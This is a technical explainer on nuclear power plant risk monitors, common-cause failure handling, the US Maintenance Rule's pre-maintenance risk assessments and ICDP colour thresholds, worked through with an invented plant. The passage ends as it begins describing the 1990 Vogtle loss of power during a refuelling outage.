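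Stored cut sets also fail when the reactor changes operating mode, because different accidents become possible. RiskWatcher does not rely on them for this reason, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It converts the PRA in advance into a form it can solve quickly, then generates new cut sets for each configuration. Heysham's three-minute wait for a new solution was close to the one to two minutes now expected, a figure Zhang and colleagues cite from a joint IAEA and NEA survey. Speed is still a problem for large models. Idaho National Laboratory lists faster solution among the three improvements that current PRA tools most need, and says the science underlying these tools has mostly not changed in over two decades.

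Analysts can also leave events out before the model is solved. In a yearly study, they may omit a rare initiating event during shutdown because the plant spends so little time in that state. Bjereld points out that the event is just as likely in an hour of shutdown as in an hour at power. A monitor calculating the risk for an hour of shutdown needs to include it. Bjereld cites IAEA guidance suggesting that a model for risk monitoring should discard only events rarer than about 1e-12 an hour, or 1e-8 a year.

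Solving the model afresh still gives an approximate answer. Epstein and Rauzy note in *Can We Trust PSA?* that almost all the available tools rely on cut sets and the rare-event approximation, which adds up the cut sets' probabilities as if no two cut sets could occur together. A common refinement, the minimal cut set upper bound, calculates 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… for cut sets with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, but it can still count overlapping combinations twice. Weglian considers the effect of this double counting very small when failure probabilities are below 0.001 and potentially significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets.

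Mishandling equipment that is out of service can also cause double counting. Weglian's tutorial has a small fault tree with five cut sets: A alone, B with E, C with D and F, C with D and E, and B with C and F. If B goes out of service, E alone is enough to cause the failure, so the combination of C, D and E is redundant. C and F together are now enough too, so the combination of C, D and F is also redundant. If the software only changes B's probability to 1 and leaves the list of cut sets unchanged, it still counts both redundant combinations. It should treat B's failure as logically true and then delete the redundant cut sets.

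Plants can check a monitor by comparing it with the PRA it came from. Zhang and colleagues say analysts usually do this for several typical configurations and expect the first 200 to 1,000 cut sets to agree. The check will find errors made in converting the PRA, but not mistakes in the PRA itself.

### The baseline, the weather and the switchyard

The invented plant's 6.35e-6 is a zero-maintenance baseline, the calculated risk with no equipment out for testing or maintenance. When analysts adapt a PRA for a risk monitor, they set the probabilities of test and maintenance events to zero because staff will enter the actual outages.

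If the average maintenance events stayed in the model, the monitor would mix real outages with average ones. Suppose that diesel A, diesel B and the pump each spend 1% of the year in maintenance, never at the same time. The yearly average CDF is then 7.2e-6. If an operator enters diesel A as out of service, a monitor that still included average maintenance on diesel B and the pump would calculate a CDF of 6.0e-5 instead of 3.6e-5. The result would be two thirds higher because it included outages that were not happening.

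Conditions outside the plant can raise the risk even if every pump is ready. At the plant described by Moreno and colleagues, staff can enter "environmental variances", which raise the frequency of an initiating event. Severe weather makes a loss of offsite power more likely, and some maintenance jobs can accidentally trip the reactor. Work in the switchyard, where the plant connects to the grid, can also interrupt offsite power. A risk analyst looks for such work in the schedule a week ahead, along with jobs on one reactor that could affect the other.

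If a storm raised the invented plant's frequency of offsite power loss fivefold, to 0.15 a year, the CDF with all equipment available would nearly double, from 6.35e-6 to 1.2e-5. With diesel A out, it would more than quadruple, from 3.6e-5 to 1.6e-4. A forecast of such a storm is therefore a much stronger reason to postpone work on a diesel than to worry about a plant with all its equipment available. These results depend heavily on the multiplier, which is itself an estimate.

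Some hazards exist only during a particular job or season. A crane can drop the reactor's lid only while lifting it, so Ringhals staff switch that event on in the model for the lift. Bjereld would like to treat natural hazards similarly, including extreme snow only in winter and organic material blocking the cooling-water intakes perhaps only in summer. A yearly average spreads the risk from both across months in which they cannot happen.

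### When a diesel fails and nobody knows why

In the example so far, diesel A has been out for planned maintenance, which is no evidence about the condition of diesel B. If A has broken down instead, the cause may also be present in B, for instance because the same technician made the same mistake on both. The monitor should give B a higher failure probability until someone finds the cause.

The model already contains the figures needed to calculate the increase. The probability that diesel A fails from any cause is 0.0205, and the probability that both diesels fail is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.0005, or 0.0009. If A has failed, the probability that B fails too is therefore 0.0009 ÷ 0.0205, or about 0.044. This is more than twice the probability for a planned outage, and it raises the CDF from 3.6e-5 to 7.1e-5.

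The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) uses a different formula that gives almost the same answer. It adds B's independent failure probability, 0.02, to the fraction of diesel failures that come from a shared cause, which here is 0.0005 ÷ 0.0205, or 0.024. The NRC wrote the document for judging inspection findings after the event. It acknowledges that the shared-cause fraction is an average over past failures of many kinds, so it may be too high or too low for the case being assessed.

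| What staff assume about diesel A | Probability that diesel B fails | CDF per year |
|---|---|---|
| It is in planned maintenance, or its fault is independent | 0.0205 | 3.6e-5 |
| It has failed from an unknown cause | 0.044 | 7.1e-5 |
| It has failed from a cause that has also disabled B | 1 | 1.5e-3 |

The top and bottom rows correspond to two of the three assumptions that Zhang and colleagues take from the IAEA and NEA survey. They consider the top one too optimistic and the bottom one too conservative. The third assumption sets the failure probability of the remaining equipment equal to the shared-cause fraction. Applied literally to this plant, it would leave out the chance that B fails independently, giving B a failure probability of 0.024 and the plant a CDF of 4.2e-5.

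According to Nuclear Engineering International, the first version of RiskWatcher treated breakdowns the same as planned preventive maintenance, and its developers were still considering whether to separate the two. For the invented plant, such a monitor would show 3.6e-5 on the night diesel A broke down, half the figure that allows for the cause of the breakdown being unknown.

American plants that calculate their own repair deadlines do not have to include the higher chance of common-cause failure in the calculation. If staff have not finished checking similar equipment by the end of the ordinary completion time, the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* for these programmes requires the plant either to include the higher chance or to take extra measures to protect the equipment that can still do the job. If the plant chooses the extra measures, the calculated risk stays at the lower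 value, although a shared fault is still possible.

People also disagree about what counts as a shared cause. In one of the NRC's examples, a diesel failed its monthly test because paint had stuck two rods in its fuel controls. Painters had worked there just after the last successful test, and nobody had recently painted the other diesel. The NRC did not consider this an independent failure, because the deeper cause was that staff had not checked that the diesel still worked after maintenance, and that lapse could have affected either machine.

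When the NRC grades such a finding, it gives no credit for a successful test of the other diesel. If it counted every success, any event that stopped short of core damage would have a risk of zero. This rule is sensible for judging how serious a lapse was, but not for a shift manager deciding what to do next. A successful start of diesel B is evidence about that diesel, and Zhang and colleagues would have analysts update the common-cause calculation once the tests are complete. However, a successful start does not rule out a fault that will stop the engine after six hours.

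Planned outages also need care when there are more than two redundant components. In a group of four pumps, a common-cause failure can disable any two, any three or all four. When one pump goes out for maintenance, the monitor should remove every combination that includes it and recalculate the probabilities of the others for a group of three. A plant may have hundreds of these groups, and modelling every possible outage in each would make the model very large.

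Zhang and colleagues propose modeling a common-cause group accurately only if it appears among the most important cut sets, and approximating the rest as long as the accumulated error stays below 1% of the baseline CDF. The Chinese plant had 205 groups, of which 24 appeared in the first 500 cut sets. The adapted model needed only about 12% of the extra events and gates that the usual method would have added, and its CDF differed from the full model's by less than 0.3% in three tests. However, all three tests took the same cooling-water train out of service, and its common-cause group first appeared in the 630th cut set. The tests therefore provide little evidence of the model's accuracy when something as important as a diesel generator is out of service.

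The model can also overstate the potential for common-cause failure when the same components appear in more than one group. The NRC warns in its guidance that this sometimes happens in its own plant models. Most of these duplicates involve emergency diesels and service water pumps.

### What the calculated risk leaves out

A risk monitor can calculate the risk only from accidents in its model. At the American plant that Moreno and colleagues described in 2019, the monitor covered failures inside the plant, treated fire only qualitatively, and had no model of high winds or external floods.

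Leaving out a hazard can change which configuration looks safer. In the invented plant, the calculated CDF is 3.2e-5 with the pump out and 3.6e-5 with diesel A out, so taking out the pump seems slightly less risky. If the model omitted a flood that happens once in 10,000 years and disables both diesels and the offsite supply, leaving only the pump, including it would raise the CDF to 1.3e-4 with the pump out and 4.1e-5 with diesel A out. Someone who relied on the original figures would take out the pump, at about three times the risk of taking out diesel A.

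Human error probabilities are harder to adjust from day to day. The pump's failure probability of 0.05 might include the chance that operators do not start it correctly. If a distracted crew raised that probability to 0.1 while diesel A was out, the CDF would be 6.7e-5, but a monitor has no entry for a distracted crew unless analysts have provided one. The monitor can also overstate the risk. Weglian expects precautions such as briefing operators on important actions to reduce the real risk even when they do not change the calculated one. Idaho National Laboratory also wants better models of how one human action depends on another. Operators who have misread the situation once are more likely to get the next step wrong, and treating the two mistakes as independent underestimates the risk.

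The probabilities themselves are also uncertain, which is called parameter uncertainty. If the pump's failure probability could plausibly be three times lower or higher than 0.05, the CDF with diesel A out could be anywhere from 1.5e-5 to 9.7e-5. Comparing configurations does not always reduce the effect of such errors, because an error may affect only one of them. With the pump out of service, its failure probability no longer affects the result and the CDF stays at 3.2e-5, so diesel A's outage could be safer than the pump's or three times as risky. The difference between the monitor's 3.6e-5 for diesel A and 3.2e-5 for the pump should therefore not decide anything on its own, but the increase to 6.2e-4 with both out is large enough to remain clear despite considerable error.

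Röwekamp, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Tasks of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Working Group WGRISK*, distinguish uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about the model's structure and its completeness. Better failure data reduce uncertainty about the parameters, but they don't make up for a hazard the model omits, such as a flood.

### What "online" means

At Moreno's plant, an "online" risk monitor is one used while the reactor is at power, as opposed to shut down for refuelling. The term does not mean that the monitor is wired to the plant's sensors. Planners enter the coming week's work in advance, and control-room staff review the assessment at the start of each shift and change it if something breaks.

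The *Review on the Application of Living PSA in Nuclear Power* uses "online" for software that calculates the risk at the present moment, which does not require sensors. Operators typed every change into Heysham's monitor, the review's example of an online system. In the next generation, which the review calls "online dynamic", the calculation takes account of when staff last inspected each component, but operators still enter the changes.

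Some plants save typing by importing data from other computer systems. RiskWatcher can take its inputs from equipment-tagging systems, electronic operator logs and maintenance schedules. For the 2018 outage plan at Ringhals 4, staff imported work orders from the plant's business software. The work orders listed all the equipment that a job affected, including valves that would stay in service while someone checked the flow through them. As a result, far too much equipment was counted as unavailable, and Bjereld reports that the resulting curve greatly overestimated the risk. The schedule also showed tests on redundant cooling trains happening at the same time, although staff intended to do them one after the other. Analysts had to review the details with the planners and correct them by hand, which took a lot of time.

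Ringhals planned to import the actual system alignments from its process information system to review an outage afterwards. This comes closer to using plant signals, but it records what is running without estimating how likely a running pump is to fail.

The displayed risk can also lag behind the plant, because even a "real-time" calculation uses the configuration last entered in the software. Under the NRC's model evaluation for calculated repair deadlines, staff must calculate the new deadline before a planned change. After an unplanned change, they have up to 12 hours, or the ordinary completion time if that is shorter.

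### Monitors that use sensors, and models that include time

Researchers have been trying to connect the risk model to the condition of the equipment, and some call the resulting systems condition-based or enhanced risk monitors. The *Review on the Application of Living PSA in Nuclear Power* describes a system that collects readings from the plant's instruments, works out the state of each component from its symptoms, changes the fault tree to match and then recalculates the risk.

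A conventional monitor gives a worn diesel the same failure probability as a new one of the same type. Suppose vibration readings on the invented plant's diesel B implied that its independent failure probability had risen from 0.02 to 0.06. With diesel A out, the CDF would be 9.6e-5, but a conventional monitor would still show 3.6e-5.

The difficult step is converting a vibration reading into the figure of 0.06. Analysts would need records of what happened to many diesels with similar readings, but a well-run plant repairs such machines before they fail. A false reading could also send staff to work on a healthy diesel, taking it out of service and raising the risk. The review describes one method that combines equipment-health predictions with a risk monitor to forecast failures and periods of high risk. Its developers tested it on a simplified PRA, which showed that the calculation works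 but not that the predictions are accurate. In Weglian's July 2026 account of current practice, a risk monitor's inputs are still maintenance, tests, breakdowns, alignments and the environment, with no step in which a sensor reading changes a failure probability.

Dynamic PRA addresses a different weakness, which is that a cut set lists what fails but not when. In the invented plant, a turbine-driven pump that fails at once counts the same as one that runs for eight hours first, although in the second case the fuel has cooled and the grid operator has had eight hours to restore power. Analysts can partly correct for this with recovery rules, but each rule covers only the cases someone has thought of. In an example from Weglian's tutorial on cut sets, a pump that starts and later stops gives operators more time to act, so a rule replaces the human error in that cut set with a less likely one.

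A dynamic PRA instead simulates accidents as they unfold, with equipment failing and operators acting at different times. Idaho National Laboratory has worked on generating a simulation model from an existing static PRA, including adjustments to common-cause failures after a component fails. In 2019 the NEA's risk working group began studying whether dynamic methods could support real decisions and what obstacles they faced. *Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study* (O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test case for comparing such methods, based on the loss of all alternating-current power, much like the accident in the invented plant. Researchers need shared test cases before they can tell whether two dynamic models agree. A control-room version would also have to finish its simulations within the minute or two that operators now expect to wait.

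## Assessing risk before maintenance under the US Maintenance Rule

The NRC's Maintenance Rule (10 CFR 50.65) requires US nuclear plants to assess the risk of maintenance before they begin it. The rule does not require a PRA or a risk monitor, and it sets no limit on the risk. Numerical thresholds come from an industry guide, which leaves plants so much choice that two of them could give the same configuration different risk colours.

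### A requirement that began as advice

The NRC issued the rule in July 1991, and it took effect in July 1996. Most of it concerns whether maintenance is working. Plants set performance goals for important equipment and monitor the results, unless they can show that preventive maintenance already keeps the equipment reliable. Once every refuelling cycle, and at least every 24 months, they must also check the balance between preventing failures and keeping equipment available. For example, a diesel generator may not start if it gets too little maintenance, but too much maintenance makes it more likely to be out of service when the grid fails.

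One sentence of the 1991 rule said that plants "should" take into account the combined effect of all the equipment out of service at once. In *Potential Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3) of the Maintenance Rule*, Callan (1997), the NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners that "should" made the assessment optional, so the agency could not enforce it. The NRC had chosen the word deliberately, but the explanation it published with the rule gives no clear reason for the choice, and elsewhere reads as though every plant would do the assessment anyway.

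By 1997 plants were doing much more maintenance at power than in 1991, often with several components out at once. The regulations were not written with this in mind. A plant could have a low baseline risk and comply with every regulation, yet go through brief risk "spikes" during maintenance. In the invented plant with two diesels and a turbine-driven pump, for example, having diesel A and the pump out together raises the CDF from 6.35e-6 to 6.2e-4 a year.

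Callan also had evidence from inspections of 21 sites, on which the NRC had issued reports by late May 1997. All 21 had set up assessment programmes, although they did not have to. Inspectors found no weaknesses at five sites. At another five, staff had failed to assess at least one configuration that the plant had entered. The other 11 had weaknesses in their programmes, but inspectors found no missed assessments among the configurations they sampled.

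The five sites missed assessments for fairly ordinary reasons. Two seem to have overlooked isolated cases. At a third, unexpected work came up after planners had frozen the schedule, and at a fourth, planners added jobs after the analysis. The fifth relied on a matrix of equipment combinations assessed in advance. The matrix did not cover some of the equipment that was out of service, and the real risk was significantly higher than it implied. Heysham's designers had rejected stored combinations for this reason.

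At the five sites without weaknesses, PRA staff took part in every stage of maintenance planning and talked routinely with operators. Those sites also had a way to reassess risk when equipment broke.

Callan set out three options. The NRC could leave the rule alone, since plants were already treating the assessment as compulsory. It could change "should" to "shall", which would let it enforce the assessment with little added burden on most plants. Or it could rewrite the provision with criteria for acceptable methods and perhaps numerical limits on risk. Callan recommended at least changing the word, but acknowledged that a plant could then use a poor method, or calculate a high risk and go ahead anyway, and still comply because it had done an assessment.

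### How industry objections changed the wording

The NRC published a draft in September 1998 to close this gap. Plants would have had to use the assessment to ensure that they did not enter "risk significant configurations" or configurations that degraded safety functions "to an unacceptable level". The agency received comments from 34 sources, nearly all of which were concerned about this provision. *Final Revision to 10 CFR 50.65 to Require Licensees to Perform Assessments* (Travers, 1999) reports three objections from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), whose comments 29 respondents supported.

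NEI complained that the draft's terms were new and subjective. The NRC staff replied that they had taken the language from the explanation published in 1991, but conceded that a duty to use the assessment results could count as a new requirement, because the 1991 rule did not specify what plants should do with them. The staff also accepted that the draft might seem to ban every risk-significant configuration, even if the increase in risk was small or brief, so they replaced that wording with a duty to "manage" the risk.

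NEI was also concerned about overlap with the technical specifications, which might allow a pump to be out for three days when the assessment indicated that it should not be. The staff answered that the time limits in the specifications are based on a single random failure, and that plants had been using them to justify taking equipment out on purpose. The limits could still serve as the assessment when one item was out and everything else was working, but they were unsuitable when several items were out at once, as NRC officials had warned the industry in letters in October 1994.

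The third objection was that the draft covered too much equipment. The final text lets plants limit the assessment to equipment that a risk-informed evaluation has shown to be significant to public safety. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted to add "for the proposed configuration" to this provision, but the adopted rule omits those words. The omission matters because equipment that has little importance on average can become important when other equipment is out of service. The industry guide partly makes up for this by allowing plants to leave out equipment modelled in the PRA only if its safety significance is low in every configuration.

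The NRC adopted the new paragraph, (a)(4), in July 1999. Before maintenance, a plant "shall assess and manage the increase in risk" that may result. Paragraph (a)(4) covers repairs and the tests that follow them, as well as the monitoring and preventive maintenance covered by the 1991 sentence. The rule now applies during shutdown as well as at power. A plant can no longer calculate a high risk and ignore it, but the rule does not define "manage" and never included the numerical limits in Callan's most ambitious option.

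### Proposed changes in 2026

The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. On 1 July 2026 it proposed its main package on reactors, which it described as the most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades (NRC, 2026). The text of that proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would not amend the Maintenance Rule, which is section 50.65. It would change sections 50.59 and 50.67 but none of the sections between them.

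Two of the proposed changes are related to paragraph (a)(4). A new section 50.220 would let plants propose alternatives wherever a regulation contains specific acceptance criteria, provided they can show an equivalent level of safety. Paragraph (a)(4) contains no such criteria, so there seems to be nothing in it for a plant to replace. The proposal would also let plants use PRA results when deciding under section 50.59 whether they can change the plant without NRC approval. This could affect some maintenance, because the industry guide calls for a section 50.59 review of temporary alterations expected to last more than 90 days at power.

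The rule also has none of the expiry dates that the NRC (2025) attached to little-used regulations in December 2025. In the same part of the regulations, those dates apply to aircraft impact assessments and an old site-review procedure. Other proposals could still change the rule. State attorneys general (2026) who oppose the July package counted more than two dozen other NRC proposals in 2026. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported what appears to be another broad proposal covering existing plants.

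### What the assessment has to cover

Because the rule gives little detail on method, plants rely on NEI's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), usually called NUMARC 93-01. Section 11 explains how to comply with paragraph (a)(4). The NRC's *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants*, a regulatory guide from May 2000, accepted an earlier version of section 11 as one way to meet the rule.

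A plant may quantify the risk, make a structured judgement about its safety functions, or do both. The judgement considers which functions the work affects, how many ways of performing them remain, how long the work will last, and how likely it is that an accident will require those functions. To quantify the risk, the plant can run its PRA or a risk monitor, or look up the combination of equipment out of service in a matrix or list derived from the PRA.

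If only one item is out of service, for no longer than its planned or permitted time, the assessment may be limited to unusual conditions outside the plant, such as severe weather or an unstable grid. Staff at the invented plant could therefore take out diesel A alone in calm weather without calculating anything, but they would need a proper assessment once a second item was out.

The guide covers accidents that start inside the plant, including floods and fires. It requires plants to consider weather and external flooding only if they are imminent or likely during the work. Many plants lack a fire analysis with results comparable to the rest of the PRA, so the guide recommends judgement for fire risk. One option is a table based on how long equipment is out and whether the plant still has some way of avoiding core damage after a fire. If it has none, the table calls for only normal work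 controls when the outage lasts less than three days and risk management actions from three to 30 days. The plant should avoid the configuration for longer periods. The three-day allowance presumably reflects the low chance of a serious fire in so short a time, but under this table a plant can briefly lose its last defence against a particular fire without taking special precautions.

### A work week at one plant

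At the two-reactor plant described by Moreno and colleagues, scheduling starts eight weeks before the work. Schedulers pass the plan to the work week coordinators four weeks before the work, and the coordinators make the first risk assessment. They look for peaks in the calculated risk and try to lower and shorten them. They also check whether a peak comes from two jobs that overlap unnecessarily.

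In one example, the schedule had a motor-driven auxiliary feedwater pump and a component cooling water pump out of service at the same time. Component cooling water carries heat away from other equipment. The overlap put the plant in yellow, the second-lowest of its four risk colours. The plant permits yellow work but avoids it where possible. Since the two jobs didn't have to happen together, the coordinator would schedule one after the other, and the plant would be green during each.

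The incremental core damage probability (ICDP) measures the risk added by a maintenance configuration. It is the rise in CDF above the baseline multiplied by the time spent in the configuration. At the invented plant, if staff take out diesel A and the turbine-driven pump together for three days, the ICDP is (6.2e-4 − 6.35e-6) × 3/365, or about 5.0e-6. If they do the jobs one after the other, with three days for each, the total is 4.5e-7. The plant spends twice as long with something out of service but adds only about a tenth of the risk.

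Separating jobs can also be the wrong choice. Suppose diesel A has its own cooling-water pump, which serves nothing else. Work on either machine disables the diesel, so doing both jobs in the same three days adds 2.4e-7, while doing them one after the other adds twice as much. Planners therefore need to know which equipment backs up which.

A week before the work, one of the plant's risk analysts checks the schedule for jobs that the coordinators missed and for subtler effects, such as those of the switchyard work mentioned earlier. For anything above green, the analyst can recommend precautions. The coordinator then presents the schedule to the director of work management, who is responsible for challenging it and approving the final version.

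A breakdown can make the approved assessment wrong within hours, and staff then have to repeat it. Under the guide, how soon they must do so depends on the breakdown's safety significance, and the new assessment must not delay staff who are restoring equipment or taking precautions. Depending on the result, the plant may have to suspend other jobs or return equipment to service.

If the crew restores the configuration before anyone has reassessed it, the guide does not require an assessment afterwards. This is reasonable during the event, since restoring equipment such as a diesel generator should take priority over the assessment. The guide also does not require plants to document the basis of each assessment, because it treats the normal work control process as a sufficient record. But a plant that uses both allowances may have trouble determining later how much risk it incurred.

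### What staff do when the risk is raised

Risk management actions are steps staff take while the risk is raised. The basic action is planning the order of the jobs. NEI also suggests briefing operators and maintenance crews, asking for management approval, or having the engineer responsible for the system attend the work. Crews can shorten the job by collecting parts and walking through the work beforehand, practising on a mock-up, or working round the clock. They can also plan how to return the equipment to service quickly if the plant needs it.

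Other actions protect the equipment that still works. With diesel A out, the hypothetical plant's staff would keep other work away from diesel B and the turbine-driven pump, and would postpone switchyard work that might interrupt grid power. They could also arrange a substitute for diesel A, using equipment that the Maintenance Rule does not cover.

If the repair of diesel A needs 36 hours of work, a crew working 12 hours a day would take three days. Crews working round the clock would take a day and a half, which halves the ICDP from 2.4e-7 to 1.2e-7. The benefit of keeping people out of diesel B's room is harder to calculate, and the guide does not require plants to try. That seems sensible, because an invented figure for the benefit could make a risky configuration look acceptable.

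### The thresholds in the industry guide

The guide offers the following thresholds for a planned configuration, taken from an older EPRI guide, as one acceptable approach. The incremental large early release probability is calculated like the ICDP, but from the large early release frequency.

| ICDP | Incremental large early release probability | What the guide recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1e-6 | Below 1e-7 | Normal work controls |
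| 1e-6 to 1e-5 | 1e-7 to 1e-6 | Consider factors that the numbers leave out, and take risk management actions |
| Above 1e-5 | Above 1e-6 | Do not normally enter voluntarily |

At its baseline CDF of 6.35e-6 a year, the invented plant accumulates a core damage probability of 1e-6 about every eight weeks. An ICDP of 1e-6 therefore adds about eight weeks' worth of ordinary risk, and an ICDP of 1e-5 adds about 19 months' worth. At a plant with a baseline of 5e-5 a year, an ICDP of 1e-6 adds only about a week's worth, so the same limit represents a much smaller relative increase at a less safe plant.

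The guide has a separate threshold for the CDF itself, 1e-3 a year. It advises plants to think carefully before voluntarily entering a configuration above this value and, if they do enter one, to stay only for a very short time and understand in detail which events cause the risk. In 2000, the NRC neither endorsed nor disapproved of this figure and said that it was still studying the subject. The 2015 edition of the guide keeps the same value.

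Without some limit on the CDF, the ICDP thresholds would allow almost anything for a short enough time. With both diesels out, the invented plant's CDF is 1.5e-3 a year, and a loss of grid power would leave it with a single pump that fails one time in twenty. Yet the ICDP would not reach 1e-6 for nearly six hours. If staff considered only the ICDP, they could take out both diesels for a five-hour job under normal work controls. The CDF threshold would prompt them to consider the job carefully first, though it is only advice and would not prohibit the work.

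The guide also lets plants choose how to calculate the increase. They may assume no other maintenance, or include average maintenance in both the baseline CDF and the CDF for the configuration. For three days with diesel A out, the ICDP is 2.4e-7 assuming no other maintenance and 4.3e-7, almost twice as high, with average maintenance included.

### Colours by multiple and colours by accumulated risk

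Plants may also base their thresholds on the rise in CDF, either as an absolute amount or relative to the baseline. Weglian gives typical values for two colour schemes. The first uses the ratio of current CDF to baseline CDF, with yellow starting at 2, orange at 10 and red at 20. The second uses accumulated ICDP, with yellow starting at 1e-6, orange at 5e-6 and red at 1e-5. The industry guide does not include the orange threshold of 5e-6.

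Applied to three days of work at the invented plant, the schemes disagree every time.

| Out of service for three days | Multiple of baseline CDF | Colour by multiple | ICDP | Colour by ICDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel A | 5.6 | Yellow | 2.4e-7 | Green |
| Turbine-driven pump | 5.0 | Yellow | 2.1e-7 | Green |
| Diesel A and the pump | 98 | Red | 5.0e-6 | Orange |

A colour based on risk multiples does not depend on how long an outage lasts. Diesel A's outage is yellow from the first minute and would still be yellow after three months, so working round the clock to shorten it would not change the colour. Measured by incremental core damage probability (ICDP), the outage stays green for 12 days, then turns yellow, and would take about four months to reach red.

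The disagreement over diesel A has fairly mild consequences, since a yellow plant only takes some extra precautions. It matters much more when the pump is out too. The configuration is then red at once under the multiples method, so a plant using that method may not plan it. Under the ICDP method, it starts green, turns yellow after 14 hours and orange just before the end of the third day, and reaches red only after 5.9 days. Its CDF of 6.2e-4 a year is below the guide's threshold of 1e-3. A plant using multiples would refuse to schedule the two jobs together, while an identical plant using ICDP could schedule them with precautions, if its technical specifications allowed the combination. Both would be following the guide, which lets each plant choose its method and thresholds.

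The refusal looks like the better decision here, because staff can separate the jobs and avoid about nine tenths of the added risk. But multiples of the baseline have a serious flaw, because they all rise when engineers make the plant safer and the baseline falls. Suppose engineers reduce the contribution from accidents other than loss of grid power from 5e-6 to 1e-6 a year. The baseline drops to 2.35e-6. With diesel A out, the CDF drops from 3.6e-5 to 3.2e-5, but it is now 13.5 times the baseline instead of 5.6 times. The plant is safer both with and without the diesel, yet the diesel's outage has gone from yellow to orange, even though its ICDP is unchanged.

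Weglian suggests basing the instantaneous thresholds on ICDP to avoid this problem. Yellow might begin at the rise in CDF that would produce an ICDP of 1e-6 in seven days, and orange at the rise that would produce it in three. These work out at 5.2e-5 and 1.2e-4 a year above the baseline. Diesel A's outage adds 2.9e-5, so it would be green, and the outage of diesel A with the pump would be orange immediately. A limit of this kind responds to a dangerous configuration before the risk has accumulated, and it doesn't penalise a plant for improving its baseline. (Another of the tutorial's examples, an ICDP of 5e-5 in seven days for orange, is probably a slip for 5e-6, because 5e-5 is five times the usual threshold for red.)

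Weglian reports that most American utilities are moving from multiples of baseline risk to accumulated risk, and that multiples are usually much more conservative. The change therefore gives planners more flexibility and fixes the problem with the baseline. Some regulatory programmes require accumulated risk anyway, including the one that lets plants calculate their own repair deadlines.

### When to reset the count, and what the colours hide

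ICDP only goes up, so a plant that never reset its count would eventually stay red permanently. Weglian mentions that plants can reset the count every week, to match their work schedules, or whenever the risk falls close enough to the baseline.

Resetting the accumulated ICDP every week can hide the risk of a long outage. Each week with diesel A out adds 5.6e-7, which is green, so the diesel could be out all year without the plant ever turning yellow. The year's ICDP would be 2.9e-5, nearly three times the threshold for red. The technical specifications would not allow this for a diesel, but they do not cover everything that is important in the PRA. A reset during a job can also understate that job's risk. If diesel A and the pump were out together for five days, with the reset halfway through, each half would be yellow at 4.2e-6, while the whole job would be orange at 8.4e-6.

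Resetting the count when risk returns to near the baseline avoids both of these problems, but the result depends on how "near" is defined. If the limit is too strict, the count will keep rising for weeks because some minor item is nearly always out of service, and the plant will eventually turn yellow for no reason that anyone can act on. A limit that is too loose may let the count restart while important equipment is still disassembled.

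A colour also doesn't show what is causing the risk. Diesel A's outage and the pump's outage are both yellow by multiples and both green by ICDP, but they call for different precautions. Staff need to protect diesel B and the pump when diesel A is out, and both diesels when the pump is out. The guide recommends looking at which accident sequences have become important in the configuration, which a crew could not tell from the colour alone.

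Neither colour scheme accounts for how often a plant repeats the same outage. If the invented plant took diesel A out for three days every month, each outage would be green by ICDP. Together they would add 2.9e-6 over the year, nearly half the plant's baseline risk. NEI expects the Maintenance Rule's performance criteria to control this accumulation to some degree, and it advises plants to assess their total added risk if they routinely cross the thresholds for risk management actions. A plant using ICDP colours would not cross them here, so it would have no prompt to add up the year's outages. Heysham 2's yearly comparison of accumulated risk with its safety case was designed to include repeated outages.

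## Planning refuelling outages

Crews at a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, replace part of the fuel, inspect the steam generators and overhaul equipment during each refuelling outage. Paragraph (a)(4) of the Maintenance Rule also applies during these outages. Plants meet it largely by counting the ways they still have to cool the fuel, and many also calculate a probability of core damage.

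### How a shut-down reactor can overheat

During an outage, electric pumps circulate water past the fuel to carry away its decay heat. If they stop for long enough, the water boils, its level drops below the top of the fuel, and the fuel overheats. Outage work weakens several defences against this at once. Crews lower the water level to get into the steam generators, which leaves less water to absorb the heat. They open the containment to move equipment in and out, so radioactivity would have a way to escape. They also use the outage to service the spare pumps, diesels and transformers, so many of these are dismantled.

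Planners use the time to boiling to judge how much time operators would have to react. This time equals the heat needed to bring the water to 100°C divided by the decay heat. Each tonne of water absorbs about 4.2 megajoules per degree, so 100 tonnes at 50°C absorb 21,000 megajoules before boiling. With 12 megawatts of decay heat, that takes 1,750 seconds, or about 29 minutes. These figures are illustrative and ignore heat absorbed by the metal.

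| Water, starting at 50°C | Decay heat | Time to boiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes (level lowered) | 12 MW | 29 minutes |
| 100 tonnes (level lowered) | 4 MW | 88 minutes |
| 1,500 tonnes (refuelling cavity flooded) | 12 MW | 7.3 hours |
| 1,500 tonnes (refuelling cavity flooded) | 4 MW | 22 hours |

Boiling does not damage the fuel straight away. At 12 megawatts, about 19 tonnes of water boil off each hour, so if 40 of the 100 tonnes were above the fuel, operators would have another two hours before the water fell to the top of the fuel. But they would have to work near a boiling reactor, possibly with the containment open.

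The time to boiling is shortest at mid-loop, when crews have drained the water to below the top of the large pipes that lead to the steam generators. The NRC's *Information Notice 2000-13* (2000) reviewed 19 American outages from 1999 and found that this time averaged about 15 minutes and ranged from 9 to 24. The pumps are also more likely to fail at mid-loop, because they can draw in air if the water level drops a little too far or operators run them too fast.

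### The loss of power at Vogtle

On 20 March 1990, unit 1 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was at mid-loop, about four weeks into an outage. One of the two transformers that supplied its safety equipment from the grid was out for maintenance, and so was one of its two emergency diesels. The containment's equipment and personnel hatches were open. At about 9:20 a.m. a truck carrying fuel and lubricants backed into a support column in the switchyard and knocked out the line to the remaining transformer.

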